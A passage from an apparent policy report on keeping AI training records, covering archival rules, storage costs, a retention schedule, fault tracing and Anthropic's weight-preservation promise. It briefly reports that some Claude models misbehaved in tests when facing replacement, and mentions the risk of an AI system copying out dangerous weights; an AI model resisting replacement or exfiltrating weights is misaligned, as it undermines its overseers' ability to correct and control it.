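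Keeping an audit trail does not by itself make it a record. NARA gives the example of an agency that logs everything its employees do on an AI platform. If the security department suspects one employee of misuse and extracts that person's entries for an investigation, those entries become a record and belong in the case file.

This is sensible for employees' searches, most of which nobody will need to see again, but it would work badly for training logs. A log that an agency used to choose a checkpoint would probably be a record, but one that nobody had consulted might not be, and agencies can destroy non-records without an approved schedule. An agency could therefore lawfully delete a log before an investigator needed it. A provenance standard should treat a training log as a record from the moment the software writes it.

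Agencies can destroy federal records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. The memorandum describes an intermediary record as one used to create a later record, and allows agencies to destroy it once the later record exists. On that wording alone, an agency could delete every checkpoint except the last.

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets an agency destroy an intermediary record only if the record exists solely to create a later one and the agency doesn't need it to meet legal obligations or as evidence of decision-making. The agency must also keep the record until the final one exists or until it has no more business use for the intermediary one, "whichever is later". A checkpoint saved only for crash recovery would usually qualify, but one that the agency tested and rejected for release probably would not, because it is evidence of the decision.

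NARA's general schedules already cover most other records of AI development. The memorandum places design and testing records under a rule in another NARA schedule, which lets agencies destroy them five years after the system is replaced or shut down, or later if they still need them. The general schedules do not cover data that an agency manages separately only to train AI. NARA is considering adding this data, and in the meantime agencies can propose their own schedules.

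This gap prevents deletion, since an agency with no approved schedule must keep any training data that counts as a federal record. The memorandum is a safer guide than the rule on intermediary records because it deals with training data specifically. The notes to that rule mention extracted datasets that feed another system, which may lead some agencies to classify training data as intermediary.

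### What storage costs allow a standard to require

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters for 90 days and saves a full 14 TB checkpoint every hour:

$$90 \times 24 = 2{,}160 \text{ checkpoints}, \qquad 2{,}160 \times 14\ \text{TB} = 30{,}240\ \text{TB}$$

This is about 30 petabytes (PB). One copy of the weights a day, without the optimizer state, would take up 90 × 2 TB, or 180 TB. A million log events of 2 kilobytes each would take up 2 GB. The last column shows what ten years of storage would cost at an assumed price of $10 per terabyte per month:

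| Material | Size | Ten years of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every hourly checkpoint | 30,240 TB | $36 million |
| One weights-only copy a day | 180 TB | $216,000 |
| 18 trillion tokens of training text, at 4 bytes each | 72 TB | $86,000 |
| A million log events | 0.002 TB | $2.40 |

A million events is far more than the roughly 20 Mehta's run needed. It would leave room for an entry at every training step and for everything the night agent did.

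A standard could require every developer, including a student who fine-tunes a small model on one computer, to keep logs, configurations and hashes. Requiring every hourly checkpoint would be unreasonable, because most developers could not afford to store them and each would differ from the next by only an hour of training. A company that can afford to train a trillion-parameter model could realistically keep a daily copy of the weights.

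### What to keep

These figures suggest a standard with different rules for different material:

| Material | Which runs or moments | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, configurations, code, test results and hashes | Every run and every saved checkpoint, including abandoned ones | Permanently |
| Full checkpoint | The start of the run, branch points, releases, and the last save before an unplanned change to the data or reward function | Ten years after the developer withdraws the last descendant, then review |
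| Weights only | Once a day in large runs | Two years after release, then review |
| Training data, including answers the model wrote | Every run | As long as any full checkpoint from the run, unless the law requires deletion |
| All other checkpoints | The remaining saves | Until no longer needed for recovery, then a residual record with the hash |

A branch point is any checkpoint from which somebody starts a second run, a fine-tune, a merge or a distillation. Marin's checkpoint at step 160,000 is one, because both Bison and Mantis started there. Developers often can't know in advance which checkpoints will become branch points, but a checkpoint must still exist when somebody branches from it, so the developer can change the checkpoint's retention schedule then.

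Under the rule about unplanned changes, Okoro would have kept the step-3,500 checkpoint instead of destroying it. Rejecting a checkpoint for release is a poor reason to destroy it, because it is still evidence.

If the 90-day run produced ten full checkpoints worth keeping, they would need 140 TB. With the daily copies and the training text, the total would be 392 TB, or 1.3% of the storage needed to keep every hourly checkpoint. The retention periods are matters of judgement. Ten years matches the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and counting from the last use follows the medicines rules. The developer of a model with public weights cannot know when the last person stops using it, so a review every ten years would have to suffice.

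### A fault discovered a year later

Suppose the developer releases this model, and a year later customers discover that it leaves a security hole in any program it writes for one type of database. The developer has full checkpoints from days 20 and 55. The fault is present in the day-55 checkpoint but not the day-20 one, so it appeared in the 35 days between them.

The event history lists 11 changes during this period, but an investigator could not tell from the history alone which one mattered. If she also had the full checkpoints but nothing else, she would have to repeat up to 35 days of training to find out when the fault appeared.

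The daily copies make this much easier. She tests the copy from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This takes at most

$$\lceil \log_2 35 \rceil = 6 \text{ tests}$$

provided the fault never went away once it had appeared. If it might have come and gone, she can test all 34 copies. She finds that the model was sound at the end of day 41 and faulty at the end of day 42. The event history shows one change on day 42, when an engineer added programming examples written by another model. The developer still has the examples, so she can read them.

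The timing strongly suggests that the new examples caused the fault, but something in the ordinary data could have caused it on the same day. The developer can check by retraining from a checkpoint saved before the change, without the new examples. Because the day 41 checkpoint has no optimizer state, an exact test has to start from day 20 and would occupy the whole cluster for 22 days. The developer could instead load the day 41 weights, reset the optimizer, and train for one day twice, once with the examples and once without. This test is rougher, but if the fault appeared only with the examples, few people would doubt the cause.

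The method would miss a fault that appeared and vanished within a day. It would also have failed if the developer had deleted the daily copies six months after release, so the table sets their retention period at two years.

### When the law requires deletion

A developer cannot promise to keep all its training data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data and can withdraw their consent to its use. Tonkin and Tourte, in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, consider it normal for datasets to change as a result. For instance, researchers often share social media datasets as lists of message identifiers, and each copy of the messages differs slightly because users delete posts or make their accounts private.

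The log can remain intact after a deletion if the developer added a long random number to each document before hashing it, the same method that protects a learning rate from guessing. To erase a document, the developer deletes the text and the random number and keeps the hash. The Merkle tree still passes every check, but nobody can use the hash to test whether a particular person's text was in the data. A residual record would give the date of the deletion and the legal reason, but the developer should remove any personal metadata from it, such as a file name that contains a person's name.

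Deleting the document weakens provenance, because nobody can then exactly repeat the training that used it. A dishonest developer could also use erasure as a pretext for removing embarrassing data. An outside custodian could make this harder by counting deletions and asking about any sudden increase.

A harder legal question is whether the developer must also delete or retrain a model that learned from the document, and it applies to every old checkpoint the developer has kept. A copyright owner may also ask a court to order a dataset or model destroyed. If the court agreed, the logs, hashes and test results would remain as a record of what the model had been.

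Copyright cases can also require preservation, as one did for OpenAI. A developer that deletes a disputed dataset as soon as someone complains may destroy evidence the complainant needs. It should stop using the data and keep it under a legal hold until a court rules or the parties settle.

### Stolen weights and obsolete software

Any stored checkpoint could be stolen. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that it could be reckless to keep the weights of a model so dangerous that its developer had to shut it down, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. One reader replied that the developer could keep such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep the last samples of smallpox.

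Old checkpoints can be more attractive to a thief than the released model. Those from before safety training have not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a full checkpoint lets the thief continue training. The risk of theft is another reason not to keep all 2,160 checkpoints, but a weaker reason not to keep ten, because an archive can store those on encrypted disks in a vault. An investigator can wait a week for two people to fetch a disk, while a crashed run needs its last checkpoint within minutes. For a model as dangerous as the one Häggström imagines, a developer might reasonably destroy the weights and keep the logs and test results.

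Weights that survive may still be hard to run. Tonkin and Tourte warn that results can change with the platform and updates to software libraries. A developer should therefore store each full checkpoint with its tokenizer, the exact software environment, and a few hundred test questions with the model's original answers. At each review, an engineer would load the checkpoint and ask the questions again. If the answers had changed, the developer could look for the cause while people who remembered the system still worked there.

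A fine-tune may also depend on its base model, because developers often store it as a small set of changes that can't be used without the base. Customers who have fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its self-serve platform can run those fine-tunes only until the company deprecates the base models. A retention schedule should therefore keep a base model at least as long as any fine-tune built on it.

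### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model and, from then on, every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this promise for reasons other than provenance. It wanted to help researchers who study past models and users who value particular ones. It was also concerned that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests of their own.

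The company called the promise "a small and low-cost first step", and the storage figures support this. The weights of 50 models with a trillion parameters each would take up 100 TB, at 2 TB per model. That is about as much as seven hourly checkpoints from a single run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI laboratories. He also pointed out that the promise would lapse if Anthropic closed, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) partly addresses this, since it commits Anthropic to trying to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. It also adds an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete, but does not specify whether a model too dangerous to keep is one.

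A company can keep a model's weights without giving anyone access to them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that paying customers can still use Opus 3, but that this is an exception. Normally, a retired model's weights stay inside the company.

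The promise covers finished models and the reports Anthropic writes when it retires them, including an interview with the model. It does not cover optimizer states, intermediate checkpoints, training data, logs, or models that Anthropic trained and then rejected without using them much. In the dispute over the enzyme, the preserved weights would let someone test whether the Claude model that did the search already contained information about the DNA repeats. The logs and training data, which Anthropic has not promised to keep, would be better evidence of whether Anthropic had trained the model on Mestre's conversations.
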